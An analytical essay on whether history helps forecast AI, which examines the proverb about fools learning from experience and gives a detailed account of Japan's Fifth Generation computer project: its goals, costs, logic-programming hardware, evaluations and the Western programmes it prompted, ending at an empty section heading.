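# Learning from history in AI forecasting: the proverb about fools and wise men, and the Fifth Generation project as a precedent

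## What does the proverb say, and what argument rests on it?

"Fools learn from experience, wise men learn from history" is a proverb used in Japan, where people usually credit it to Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of the German Empire. Applied to artificial intelligence, it means that anyone who wants to know what to expect of AI should first study how earlier technological promises turned out. People often cite the Fifth Generation project as a precedent. This Japanese state research programme began in 1982 and aimed to build parallel computers for reasoning with knowledge.

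Whether this is good advice depends on an argument that the proverb leaves out. The exact wording also matters more than one might expect.

### The wording and its origin

The Japanese proverb, *gusha wa keiken ni manabi, kenja wa rekishi ni manabu*, contrasts experience with history. The German sentence it supposedly comes from doesn't mention history. It begins "Nur ein Idiot glaubt, aus den eigenen Erfahrungen zu lernen" (only an idiot believes that he learns from his own experience), and the speaker then says he prefers to learn from the experience of others, to avoid making his own mistakes. The Japanese writer nishio (2017), in *The fool learns from experience, the wise learn from history*, compared the two versions and objected that the Japanese one seems to belittle experience and send people to history books, whereas the experience of others includes a mistake somebody else made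 yesterday.

The difference in wording matters for AI. Under the German wording, a company that studies another company's failed chatbot project from last month is learning as the proverb recommends, and so is anyone who reads other people's test results on a current model. Only under the Japanese wording does the reader need to study history such as the Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982.

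The German version also says that the fool only thinks he learns, while the Japanese version accepts that he does, though from a poor source. The English form on Quotewise's *Fools say that they learn by experience* keeps the German version's scorn for him.

Bismarck may never have said the proverb about fools and wise men. Today in Science History's *Otto von Bismarck Quotes* gives a printed source for his remark that politics is an art and not a science, but none for the proverb. The site's editor marks the proverb "attributed", asks readers to help find a primary source, and thinks it was probably already in use before anyone credited it to Bismarck. The German text doesn't settle the question, because nishio calls it the original without citing a speech, letter or book.

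The thought itself is at least two thousand years old. Polybius, the Greek historian of Rome's rise, had just described the destruction of a Roman army in Africa when he stopped to explain why he recorded such things. Laudator Temporis Acti's *Learning from the Mistakes of Others* (2021) reproduces the passage in Greek and English. People can improve in two ways, Polybius wrote, through their own errors or through other people's. Their own make the more striking lesson and other people's the less painful one, so nobody should choose the painful way who can avoid it. From this he concluded that the best education for real life is the experience one gets from serious history, because history alone makes us good judges without doing us harm. (That last step is too quick. Watching a neighbour's mistake is harmless too, which is more or less nishio's point.)

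Benjamin Franklin made a similar point in *Poor Richard's Almanack* in 1743 and repeated it in *The Way to Wealth* in 1758. The quotation site WIST gives the line as "Experience keeps a dear school, yet Fools will learn in no other", where "dear" means expensive. The line "Wise Men learn by other's harms; Fools by their own" is closer to the proverb. Quotewise attributes it to Franklin but gives no date or source.

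Polybius and Franklin were both concerned with how much people suffer to learn a lesson. Polybius conceded that people learn more clearly from their own disasters, but he recommended history because learning from it doesn't hurt. A forecaster worries instead about whether the lesson is correct, and a lesson learned without suffering can easily be wrong.

No writer in Japanese or English seems to have applied the proverb to AI booms or to the Fifth Generation project, but the same reasoning is common without it. The Conversation's *We've been here before* opens with a 1958 computer and complains that many of AI's current proponents seem to have forgotten the field's failures and the reasons for them. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, developed the idea further for a leading AI conference. He sees little awareness among researchers of earlier booms and busts. To raise that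 awareness, he compares today's large language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task.

### Some terms, with a kitchen

Suppose a fitter promises a couple a new kitchen in six weeks, but their neighbours' kitchen took fourteen. If the couple conclude that theirs will take about as long, they are drawing a *historical analogy*, an inference that a present case will turn out like a past one because the two are alike in some respects. The past case (the neighbours' kitchen) is the *source case*, and the present case (the couple's own) is the *target case*.

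The couple could also ask their neighbours and learn that seven of ten kitchen installations ran late. Those ten are a *reference class*, the set of past cases that the couple treat as similar to their own. The *base rate* of lateness is how often it occurred in that class, here seven in ten. If the whole town believes that a modern kitchen can be installed in a weekend, that is *hype*, meaning public expectations of a technology that exceed what it can deliver in the time stated.

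The part about time matters for the 1958 computer in The Conversation's article. This was the Perceptron, a room-sized machine with a new type of circuitry. According to the New York Times, the US Navy said it would lead to machines that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. Machines can now talk, see and write, but anyone who expected this within a few years of 1958 had still fallen for hype.

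An *AI winter* is a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fell after a boom. Wikipedia's *AI winter* traces the term to a public debate in 1984 at the annual meeting of the American AI association. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading researchers who had been through a lean stretch in the 1970s, warned business there that enthusiasm had got out of control and that disappointment would follow. It did, a few years later. By the standard of the proverb these two were fools, since they were learning from their own experience, and they were right. (One case settles little about how well people learn from experience in general, which psychologists have tested.)

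*Human-level AI* means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though writers define it differently and many prefer the term "artificial general intelligence". An AI winter is a decline in funding and belief rather than a limit on capability, so it does not rule out human-level AI. Senator gives the internet as an example of a technology that struggled after the hype of the late 1990s and then transformed the world.

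### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for consulting history before judging AI goes like this:

1. Nobody has lived through the arrival of very capable AI, so personal experience of it is thin.
2. Other people have lived through earlier technological promises, and there are records of what came of them.
3. Those earlier cases resemble the present one in what decides the outcome.
4. So they should guide what we expect of AI.

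Step 1 is weaker than it was a few years ago. Senator cites a figure of 78% for the share of organisations that use AI in at least one function, so many people now have first-hand experience of current AI. The step still holds for human-level AI spreading through an economy, which nobody has experienced, but it holds less and less for anything short of that.

Step 2 is broadly true, but the records are messier than people who cite them tend to admit. Senator counts two AI winters, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, disputes the first. It describes the 1970s as a time of steady growth for AI researchers and says the real winter came only after a government-funded bubble in the 1980s. The number of AI booms that ended in winter is therefore either one or two, depending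 on which account one trusts. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, also warned that most accounts of AI's past come from insiders and developers, usually with a narrowly American view.

Most people will grant the first two steps, but the conclusion follows only if step 3 also holds. The important words in step 3 are "in what decides the outcome", because any two cases are alike in something. The couple's kitchen may have the same green cabinets as the neighbours', but that is no reason to expect the same delay. To use the analogy well, the couple need to know why the neighbours' job ran late and whether that cause is present in their own house. If the neighbours lost two months because the fitter found lead pipes behind the wall, the couple need to know whether they have lead pipes too.

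Senator writes that people came to see expert systems as a failed technology because the programs were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn, coped badly with uncertain information, and cost a lot to build and maintain. Some of these problems do not apply to language models. They learn from text, so nobody has to extract knowledge from specialists and write it down rule by rule, a task that researchers in the 1980s believed was the main obstacle. Senator also notes that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Solving medical diagnosis was little help to doctors, because diagnosis takes up little of their work. An AI system that does one task very well could have the same limitation, though one that can also do the rest of the job might not. The lesson to draw from expert systems therefore depends on which cause of failure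 one thinks was decisive, and on what AI turns out to be able to do.

### The opposite saying

Hegel rejected the third step across the board. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, from the 1820s, he remarked that peoples and governments have never learned anything from history or acted on lessons drawn from it. (Bismarck gets the credit for a version of this too, on Quotewise's *What we learn from history is that no one learns from history*, again with no source. That would put him on both sides of the question.)

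If Hegel's remark only describes how people behave, it doesn't contradict the proverb; it would just mean that wise men are scarce. But Hegel also had a reason. He thought each age's circumstances are so particular that it has to decide from within them, and that general maxims from the past are of no use. This is a real objection, but it is too sweeping as it stands, because a situation can be unique in some respects and still resemble earlier ones in others that matter. The objection applies to AI only if AI is new in the respects that decide the outcome.

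The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, tries to show that it does. He describes a pattern in which uncertain people turn to history and come away with a story whose reassuring ending is more consoling because it is left unspoken. They then underestimate both the danger and the newness of their situation. His main example is the popular comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Tooze thinks the comparison fails on political economy, because private greed, junk bonds and financial engineering drive the AI race. He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have set off a massive stock market crash.

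The complaint about consolation is the weaker of the two, because it concerns why people pick the analogies they do, and a comforting analogy may still be correct. It is also unclear who is comforted in the case of hype, since "this is just another bubble" soothes people who are afraid of AI and alarms people who own the shares. The point about political economy is much stronger, because it names a difference that plausibly matters to how things end, namely whether anyone is in a position to stop. But to find that difference, Tooze had to compare the two cases and ask what drove each of them, as step 3 requires, and he found that the drivers were different. His own picture of the present also borrows parts of several precedents. It mixes *Dr Strangelove*, Gordon Gekko and *The Big Short*, which stand for nuclear peril, the Wall Street of the 1980s and the crash of 2008.

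### Three things history might supply

People who argue about "the lessons of history" for AI often want different things from the past, and how much resemblance step 3 must establish depends on what they want.

A specific prediction is the hardest to justify. The prediction that the language-model boom will end in a winter because the expert-systems boom did rests on a single case. It is justified only if we have correctly explained why that boom failed, the same cause is at work today, and nothing new would change the result. Senator, who knows the expert-systems boom well, does not predict a winter, although his abstract assumes that the current enthusiasm will wane. He lists three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, inflated expectations go unmet and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology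 is good for. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did, and he finds it "not inconceivable" that AI based on language models will end up there.

A base rate doesn't need a causal explanation, but it does need other support. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust. To apply a figure like this to AI, a forecaster needs a rule for what belongs in the class, fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes; a count that includes quiet successes as well as famous crashes; and a reason to put today's AI in that class rather than another. AI's own winters, at one or two cases, are too few to give a base rate. A base rate also applies only to the outcome that was counted. The busts here are financial, with share prices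 falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. They include British bicycle makers of the 1890s, although the bicycle itself succeeded. Three in four may be a sensible starting point for someone who holds AI shares, but it is not the probability that AI will fall short of human level.

The least demanding way to use history is as a list of things to check. It requires only that some factor mattered in past cases and that evidence can show whether it is present now. Warren and Gildea also use history this way. They write that AI shares two traits with past busts: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the buildout. In past busts, companies also built ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea think AI differs here, because they estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of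 the data centres now in service.

Such a list holds only what went wrong before, so it helps little against the kind of novelty that worries Tooze. But a mistaken item does little damage. The couple can ask the fitter to open up the wall before work starts, and if the pipes are copper, they have lost an afternoon and can stop worrying about the neighbours' fourteen weeks.

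## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project attempt, and what came of it?

Whether the Fifth Generation project failed depends on what its planners wanted from it, and in 1981 they gave two rather different accounts of their aims. People who cite the project as a warning about AI usually assume that it failed.

### What the planners promised, and what other people heard

In the mid-1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had guided the growth of the country's steel, car and electronics industries, asked the non-profit Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) to study a computer that would break with existing designs. The main study ran from 1979 to 1981. Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones by then, so officials wanted the next national project to take risks on original technology. Koichi Furukawa, a member of the planning group,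 recalled well over a hundred meetings in a later summary of the whole project, which Kahaner (1993) reproduced for American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

The name came from the habit of sorting computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very large numbers of components. The fifth generation would differ in how it worked. An ordinary computer of the time carried out one instruction after another on a single processor. The new one would have many processors working at once, and its basic operation would be drawing a conclusion from stored knowledge.

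The engineering goal was a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is one step of a proof. The planners allowed ten years: three for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. In 1982 the government and the computer manufacturers founded an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to do the work. The companies lent it researchers for a few years at a time, and MITI paid for the research.

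JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) describes a much grander goal, systems whose intelligence would approach that of a human being. People would talk to them in everyday language, and the machines would learn, understand speech and pictures, translate between languages and take over some programming work. The planners expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, raising productivity in farming, fishing and offices, saving energy and helping Japan cope with an ageing population. They set 1990 as the target year for prototypes.

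The press mostly repeated the grander version and presented the project as a race. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story that reported the project's end and described it as a bold effort "to seize the lead in computer technology". Some years earlier, Tech Monitor had reported that MITI had approved a final machine that would run 500 times as fast as the best mainframes and interpret human speech, with a prototype ready within three years. ICOT had already turned away from speech by the time of that report.

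Some of the project's defenders blame its reputation on this kind of coverage. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist, wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the public had mistaken a long-range vision for the final targets. Nakamura and Shibuya go further in *Japan's technology policy* (1996), arguing that the project never aimed at industrial competitiveness and was mainly meant to do basic research for the benefit of the international community.

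Bibel is right that the specification is modest and contains nothing about human-like intelligence. But the public got the vision from the planners, who had published it themselves. Nakamura and Shibuya overstate their case. JIPDEC did stress international contribution in 1981, but in the same pages it listed meeting international competition among the purposes of the new computers, and it expected the project to give Japan "bargaining power". The planners promised a prototype by 1992, not a finished product, and hoped for the rest.

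### What it cost

Furukawa put the budget at about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second and a little under 25 billion for the third, which MITI extended from three years to four, for a total of about 54 billion over eleven years. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives 54.15 billion. Some sources give just under 57 billion, which almost certainly includes the two-year follow-on project that ended in March 1995. Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994) puts the cost of the follow-on at 1.3 billion yen a year, and adding two years of that to Ishikawa's figure gives 56.75 billion.

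The dollar figures vary far more, mainly because the yen rose from about 250 to the dollar in 1982 to about 110 in 1993. Dividing the yen total by each dollar figure gives the exchange rate behind it:

| Dollar figure | Yen per dollar | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 178 (for 57 billion yen) | An average rate over the life of the project |
| 400 to 417 million | 130 to 135 | The rate of 1991 and 1992 |
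| 500 million | 108 | The rate of 1993 and 1994 |
| 850 million | 64 | No actual rate; probably an announced sum |

Converting each stage's spending at the exchange rates of its own years gives roughly 350 million dollars, the fairest single figure. The 850 million can't be a conversion of what MITI spent, since that would require a rate of 64 yen to the dollar, and the dollar has never fallen that low. Histories usually give it as the amount set aside in 1981, so it is most likely an early announcement, perhaps including money that companies were hoped to contribute. Announced figures did exceed actual spending. Tech Monitor's article put the final stage at about 240 million dollars, or more than 30 billion yen at the time, but the stage cost under 25 billion yen even with its extra year.

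The economists Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, used the project to ask whether a consortium of government and companies is a good way to do basic science. The project was small by industry standards. Its most expensive year was fiscal 1991, at 7.2 billion yen (some accounts mistakenly print 7.2 million). Japanese electronics and communications companies spent about 300 times that amount on research and development in 1990. IBM alone spent about 370 billion yen in 1982, almost seven times the cost of the whole project.

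### Running a program as a proof

The planners wanted one technology that would serve both knowledge and parallel processing, and they chose *logic programming*. This means writing a program as logical statements, so that running it means proving a conclusion from them. A small railway shows how it works:

```
direct(tokyo, sendai).
direct(tokyo, nagoya).
direct(nagoya, kyoto).

reach(X, Y)  if  direct(X, Y).
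reach(X, Y)  if  direct(X, Z)  and  reach(Z, Y).
```

The top three lines are facts, such as that there is a direct train from Tokyo to Sendai. The other two are rules. One can reach Y from X if there is a direct train, or if there is a direct train to some station Z from which one can reach Y. None of the lines specifies how to search for a route.

Now someone asks `reach(tokyo, kyoto)`. The computer tries the upper rule and looks for a direct train from Tokyo to Kyoto, but finds none. It moves to the lower rule, which requires a direct train from Tokyo to some Z, and the first match is Sendai. It must then show that Kyoto can be reached from Sendai, but neither rule helps because no trains leave Sendai. So the computer *backtracks* by returning to its last choice and replacing Sendai with the next match, Nagoya. There is a direct train from Nagoya to Kyoto, which completes the proof, so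 the answer is yes.

The computer can also use the same five lines to answer questions that their author may not have had in mind. Given the query `reach(tokyo, W)`, it lists every station W for which it can find a proof: Sendai, Nagoya and Kyoto. A large part of the appeal was that a specialist could state what is true in some field and the machine would work out what follows.

A *logical inference* is one successful match between something to prove and a rule or fact. The search for Kyoto took eight inferences, including the detour to Sendai, though the finished proof needs only four. Computer scientists measured a machine's speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A typical workstation of the early 1980s performed about 100,000 per second, so the planners wanted a machine 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast.

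Researchers also had reason to hope that logic programs would suit parallel machines. One processor could explore the Sendai branch while another explored the Nagoya branch, without the programmer having to arrange it.

### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT began with Prolog, a logic programming language from Europe that works much as in the railway example. Furukawa wrote that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before, so the researchers had to build their own workstation and much else. They soon found that Prolog had no way to express *concurrency*, meaning several processes that run side by side and exchange information. Furukawa called this a serious problem inherent in the language.

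A machine with hundreds of processors needs this for its most basic software. An operating system, for example, has to handle a keyboard, a disk and several users' programs at once. Backtracking gets in the way here. If one process sends a result to another and then backtracks, the other process has been working from something that its sender no longer holds, and so has every process further down the line. (A process that has printed a page can't backtrack at all.)

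Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had designed the Relational Language as a possible solution, and in 1982 Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist visiting ICOT, devised another, Concurrent Prolog. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT studied both and designed a language with simpler rules, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). GHC became the core of KL1, which ICOT used for the rest of the project.

All these languages rely on *committed choice*. Each rule begins with a test called a guard. When several rules could apply, the computer checks their guards, picks a rule whose guard succeeds and drops the others for good. It never backtracks, so a process can safely act on data it receives from another process.

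In the railway example, both trains out of Tokyo would pass any simple guard. The computer might commit to Sendai, find no train onward and report failure, although the route through Nagoya exists. A "yes" from such a program still proves that there is a route, but a "no" means only that this one attempt found none. In Prolog, a "no" for this small network would mean that there is no route. A programmer can restore the missing search, for instance by having the program keep a list of every station reached so far, but logic programming was largely meant to spare people the work of writing the search themselves.

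Furukawa nonetheless called GHC the most important achievement for the success of the project. Once KL1 was fixed, one group could design hardware to run it while another wrote software in it. ICOT later wrote a theorem prover in KL1 that handled full first-order logic and was among the fastest anywhere, so critics seem to overstate the case when they say that committed choice threw away most of what made logic worth having. But full logic was available only in programs written on top of KL1, and each of these had to organise its own search. KL1 therefore wasn't quite the single logical language that the planners had wanted to connect the hardware with the knowledge.

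This work took up much of the project. Feigenbaum and Shrobe write in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993) that ICOT chose to focus on languages and methods for logic programming, with special hardware to support them.

### The machines and the speed target

ICOT's early machine was the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation designed to run an extended form of Prolog. ICOT later connected 64 such processors in the Multi-PSI, then developed the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) in five models with different internal designs. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors. PIM/m and PIM/c had 256 each, and the other two had 16 each. The processors had special instructions for the most frequent operations in KL1.

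The Committee for Development and Promotion of Basic Computer Technology (1993) gave the official verdict that March in its *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project Final Evaluation Report*. The committee reported peak speeds of 156 million LIPS for PIM/p and 153 million for PIM/m, which it described as the fastest inference in the world and about a hundred times the speed of a large general-purpose computer. It concluded that ICOT had far exceeded its target of 100 million LIPS.

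The measurements look sound, but the target is only half of the original one. The planners had asked for 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, so ICOT's result was near the bottom of that range. They had also asked for a prototype with a thousand processors. ICOT built slightly more than a thousand, but spread them over five machines, the largest of which had about half that number. Furukawa forecast that a machine filling a large cabinet could reach 1 billion LIPS by about 2000.

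Peak speed is also weak evidence that hundreds of processors can cooperate on a real problem, which many people doubted in 1982. With perfect cooperation, 256 processors would run a program 256 times as fast as one. The committee reported speedups on 256 processors of more than 200 times for the theorem prover, 166 times for a program that simulates electronic circuits, 92 times for one that plans the wiring on a chip and about 85 times for one that compares proteins. These results are uneven but good for irregular problems, in which nobody can predict where the work will pile up. They are probably the project's strongest technical achievement. Overbeek, in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, thought it likely, "but far from certain", that ICOT's ideas would play a central role in later software for parallel machines.

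### How ordinary processors caught up

While ICOT was building special processors for logic, companies such as Sun, Intel and DEC were making ordinary ones faster every year. For the follow-on project, ICOT's researchers wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into the common language C so that it can run on ordinary computers. In ICOT's own measurements, reported by Uchida, the version released in November 1993 reached 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on DEC's new Alpha chip. A single PIM processor reached between 300,000 and 600,000.

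So within about two years of the PIM's early successes, an ordinary chip ran ICOT's language at least six times as fast as the chip ICOT had designed for it. About forty Alphas would have matched the peak speed of the 256-processor PIM/m, if no speed were lost in coordinating them. Furukawa estimated that the speed of ICOT's single processors had quadrupled every three years. At that pace, a new ICOT processor in 1994 might have reached about 2.4 million LIPS, about as fast as the Sun and much slower than the Alpha.

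Special instructions give a chip a one-time advantage. After that, it has to keep up with chips that sell in far larger numbers, whose makers can afford to redesign them constantly. Makers of workstations for Lisp, the language of American AI research, lost their market in the same way at about the same time.

In 1981 the project's planners argued that the speed of light limits how fast a single processor can run, so further gains would have to come from many processors working together. They were right, but about twenty years early. Single processors kept getting faster until the mid-2000s, when heat and power consumption stopped the rise in clock speeds and manufacturers began putting several processors on a chip. Parallel machines are now everywhere, but someone who invested in parallel computing in 1982 because they expected single processors to reach their limit soon would have lost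 the money.

More surprisingly, the planners had also foreseen the cheap, powerful chips that overtook their project. In the same JIPDEC report, they predicted that a processor the size of a current mainframe's would fit on one chip within a few years, and that individuals would own computers comparable to the large machines of the day. They hoped that cheap chips would make unusual designs affordable, but they do not seem to have worked out how good conventional designs would become.

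### What people ran on the machines

ICOT and its partner companies wrote about twenty experimental applications for the PIM. MGTP, a theorem prover, did best. On 256 processors, it ran 400 to 1,000 times as fast as OTTER, the leading American prover, did on a single workstation. On one PIM processor, it was still two to five times as fast, partly because it used a better method. It also proved some open cases of a Canadian mathematician's problem about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure.

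HELIC-II, a legal reasoning program, took the facts of a criminal case, searched for similar precedents and proposed ways the law might apply. Searching the precedents took more than two hours on one processor and about three minutes on 64. The program solved some problems from the Japanese bar examination. But Uchida, who worked at ICOT, described the ultimate goal of this research as very far away, partly because lawyers and computer scientists found it hard to work together. The project also produced a Go program, which played like an average amateur and came fourth in the 1992 computer Go world championship.

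The project left most of its more ambitious promises of 1981 unfulfilled. ICOT never built the systems for speech and images. The evaluation committee explained that a machine needs an enormous amount of background knowledge to treat speech or pictures as knowledge, and that this had become clear only during the research. Work on conversation met the same obstacle. Early in the project, ICOT demonstrated a system that held a dialogue using suitable example sentences. Its researchers then found that ordinary conversation also depends on context across many sentences and on knowledge of the world, so they stopped refining the demonstration and worked on grammars, dictionaries and tools. They left others to collect world knowledge, including the American CYC project, which was recording everyday facts by hand.

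That decision was sensible, but it set back the original vision, because fast inference can only derive what already follows from the statements it is given. A machine that makes 150 million inferences a second from three facts about trains still cannot derive anything about buses.

### Software for five machines

The applications remained experiments. According to Uchida, a high-level committee that MITI convened near the end of the project concluded that the results deserved high academic marks but were too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Bibel estimated the economic impact in 1992 as "probably close to zero", but added that economic impact is the wrong measure for basic research and that it might become enormous in the long run.

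The hardware was part of the difficulty, because many of the 77 programs that ICOT released free in August 1992 would run only on a PIM, and hardly anyone outside the project had access to one. Uchida admits that ICOT wondered whether anybody would be interested. By late 1994, people at some 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded about 12,000 files, mainly for research and teaching. PIM/p and PIM/m ended up in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

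The project was more successful at training researchers. In fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and another 500 people worked on the project in companies. About 30 of these researchers moved to major universities over the next two years, many with doctorates based on their work for the project. The New York Times put the number of engineers trained in advanced computer science at hundreds, perhaps thousands. The plan also changed how European governments organised computing research, according to Treleaven in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*.

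### Who did the judging

Almost everyone who officially evaluated the project had some connection with it. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* shows that for the June 1992 workshop, ICOT invited foreign scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, partly to thank them. The Japanese participants included MITI, ICOT and the computer manufacturers.

Shapiro (1992), one of the guests, compared the workshop to "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with one logic programmer after another praising the project and asking for more of it. He then wondered whether such uniform opinions might be sensible after all. Shapiro had his own stake as the inventor of Concurrent Prolog, and he too recommended that ICOT continue, with grants for outside groups that used its software.

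That makes his criticisms more persuasive. He thought ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that logic programming was practical. But he and others who believed in the approach had hoped that by 1992 its superiority would be beyond doubt and commercial uses would be well under way, and neither had happened. He blamed this partly on lack of time, but more on ICOT developing applications in an artificial setting instead of having the people who needed them do it. He reported that most speakers at the workshop considered the hardware less important in the long run than the software, and that some called it a mistake to spend so much on hardware.

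The final evaluation of March 1993 is more flattering. Its bias lies mostly in the standards the committee chose, since the speeds it reports agree with other sources. The committee compared the PIM only with the lower end of the speed target. The original plan included a special machine to store and search knowledge, and the committee counted this goal as achieved because the PIM had a file system. It conceded that there were no speech or image systems, but considered the underlying techniques proven through other applications. It also wrote that people would recognise the true breakthrough once the technology had developed further, which nobody could check in 1993.

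Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, told the New York Times that critics had called it too reckless ten years earlier and were now complaining that it had failed to achieve its grand goals.

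## Did history help people judge the project while it was running?

Between 1983 and 1987, before anyone could know how the Fifth Generation project would end, a number of people published judgments of it, most of which relied on some precedent. These judgments provide a small test of the proverb. History alone didn't settle the argument, because there were equally respectable precedents for expecting Japan to take over the world's computer industry and for expecting another round of broken promises.

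### Why a Japanese victory looked likely

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about Japan's project in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. According to Garvey, they argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a nation's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so it had to dominate computing and build an industry around knowledge, and they saw its project as a bid to become the world's leading industrial power. Unless Americans responded with a large project of their own, the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Reviewing the book for the New York Times, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) remarked on its "trembling finger" and thought it went considerably further than the usual books about Japanese productivity.

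This argument explains why Japan would want such machines, but not why it would be able to build them. People relied on the ministry's record as evidence that it could. Gaines wrote in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* in 1984 that Japan's competitive success in cars and semiconductors made its plans for high technology credible, and that this credibility was already helping Western researchers justify related work.

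The Fifth Generation project had a lot in common with Japan's earlier efforts in cars and memory chips, including the ministry, MITI, and its habit of getting rival companies to cooperate. But in the earlier efforts, Japanese companies had set out to make a known product better and cheaper. The new project had to invent a product that nobody had, which was why MITI's officials chose it. So people used a record of catching up to predict success at invention, although the planners had publicly explained the difference in 1981.

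The project's name also suggested a precedent, since after four generations of computers a fifth seemed due. Gaines examined the count and found it unreliable. The early generations had followed IBM's launches of new families of machines, but after the third, IBM improved its designs gradually instead of replacing them. He quoted another writer's complaint that, going by components, the most powerful computers of 1979 and 1980 belonged to the second and third generations, while the most trivial hobbyist's machine belonged to the fifth. He also found a 1974 forecast that the fifth generation would store its data in magnetic bubbles.

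Gaines then drew up his own count. He gave each generation eight years, matched them to a business cycle, and predicted that the fifth would end by 1988, when Lisp workstations would be cheap enough for the consumer market. Instead, the market for them collapsed at about that time. For 1988 to 1995 he predicted a sixth generation, which he called speculative, with optical logic, organic components and research on machine emotion and awareness. The spacing of past events helps to date the next one only if whatever set that spacing is still at work, and IBM, which had set it for the earlier generations, no longer did.

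Garvey compares the effect of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to found the military research agency later called DARPA. Feigenbaum and McCorduck invited the comparison by asking for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. But Sputnik was in orbit, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. In 1983 the Fifth Generation project consisted of a plan, an institute with about forty researchers and some early hardware. The Sputnik precedent was useful for predicting how Americans would react to a foreign rival, but not for predicting whether the rival's machines would work.

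### What the alarm paid for

Four large programmes followed in the West. The dollar figures for the public ones are Garvey's.

| Programme | Who ran it | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | A consortium of 13 American corporations | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993 | DARPA | 1 billion dollars |
| Alvey, 1984 to 1990 | The British government, with industry | 500 million dollars |
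| ESPRIT, from 1984 | The European Community, with industry | 1.5 billion dollars over five years |

Garvey gives the book much of the credit for these, but the dates don't fit well. American companies founded MCC in 1982, the British committee under John Alvey reported in the same year, and European governments approved a pilot phase for ESPRIT that December, all before the book appeared. The Japanese announcement of October 1981 had been enough to prompt them. A British delegation went to the Tokyo conference where the project was presented, considered an invitation to take part, and concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach. Only the Strategic Computing Initiative was still taking shape when the book came out.

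The three public programmes together had budgets of about 3 billion dollars, more than eight times the roughly 350 million that Japan spent. (The comparison is loose, since Alvey and ESPRIT also paid for work on chips and ordinary software engineering.)

Their results were much like the Japanese ones, useful in places but well short of the aim. The Strategic Computing Initiative was supposed to lead to machines that could see, hear, speak and think. By the late 1980s its managers could tell that it would not, and Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut the initiative's AI research deeply. The initiative's work on autonomous vehicles fed into later driverless cars. It also funded DART, a program for planning military transport, which by one much-repeated estimate had repaid thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI by 1995. If that is even roughly right, the initiative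 was a good investment for reasons unrelated to the bad forecast about Japan that it began with.

MCC housed CYC, the collection of everyday facts, but the consortium never gave its members a decisive lead, and they voted to close it in 2000. Alvey restored the AI research funding that the British government had cut in the 1970s and got companies and universities working together, but its main purpose was to halt the decline of the British computer industry. In 1990, the year it ended, the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. ESPRIT ran until 1998 and made cross-border research routine, while European computer makers kept losing ground.

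Garvey is right that people judged these programmes by a different standard from the Japanese one. He quotes someone at a conference on the American programme who already considered it a success because "We've got the money." But he goes too far when he complains that nobody held these programmes to account in the same way. The British government commissioned a formal evaluation of Alvey, and two historians wrote a book about the Strategic Computing Initiative.

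### Two sceptical reviews

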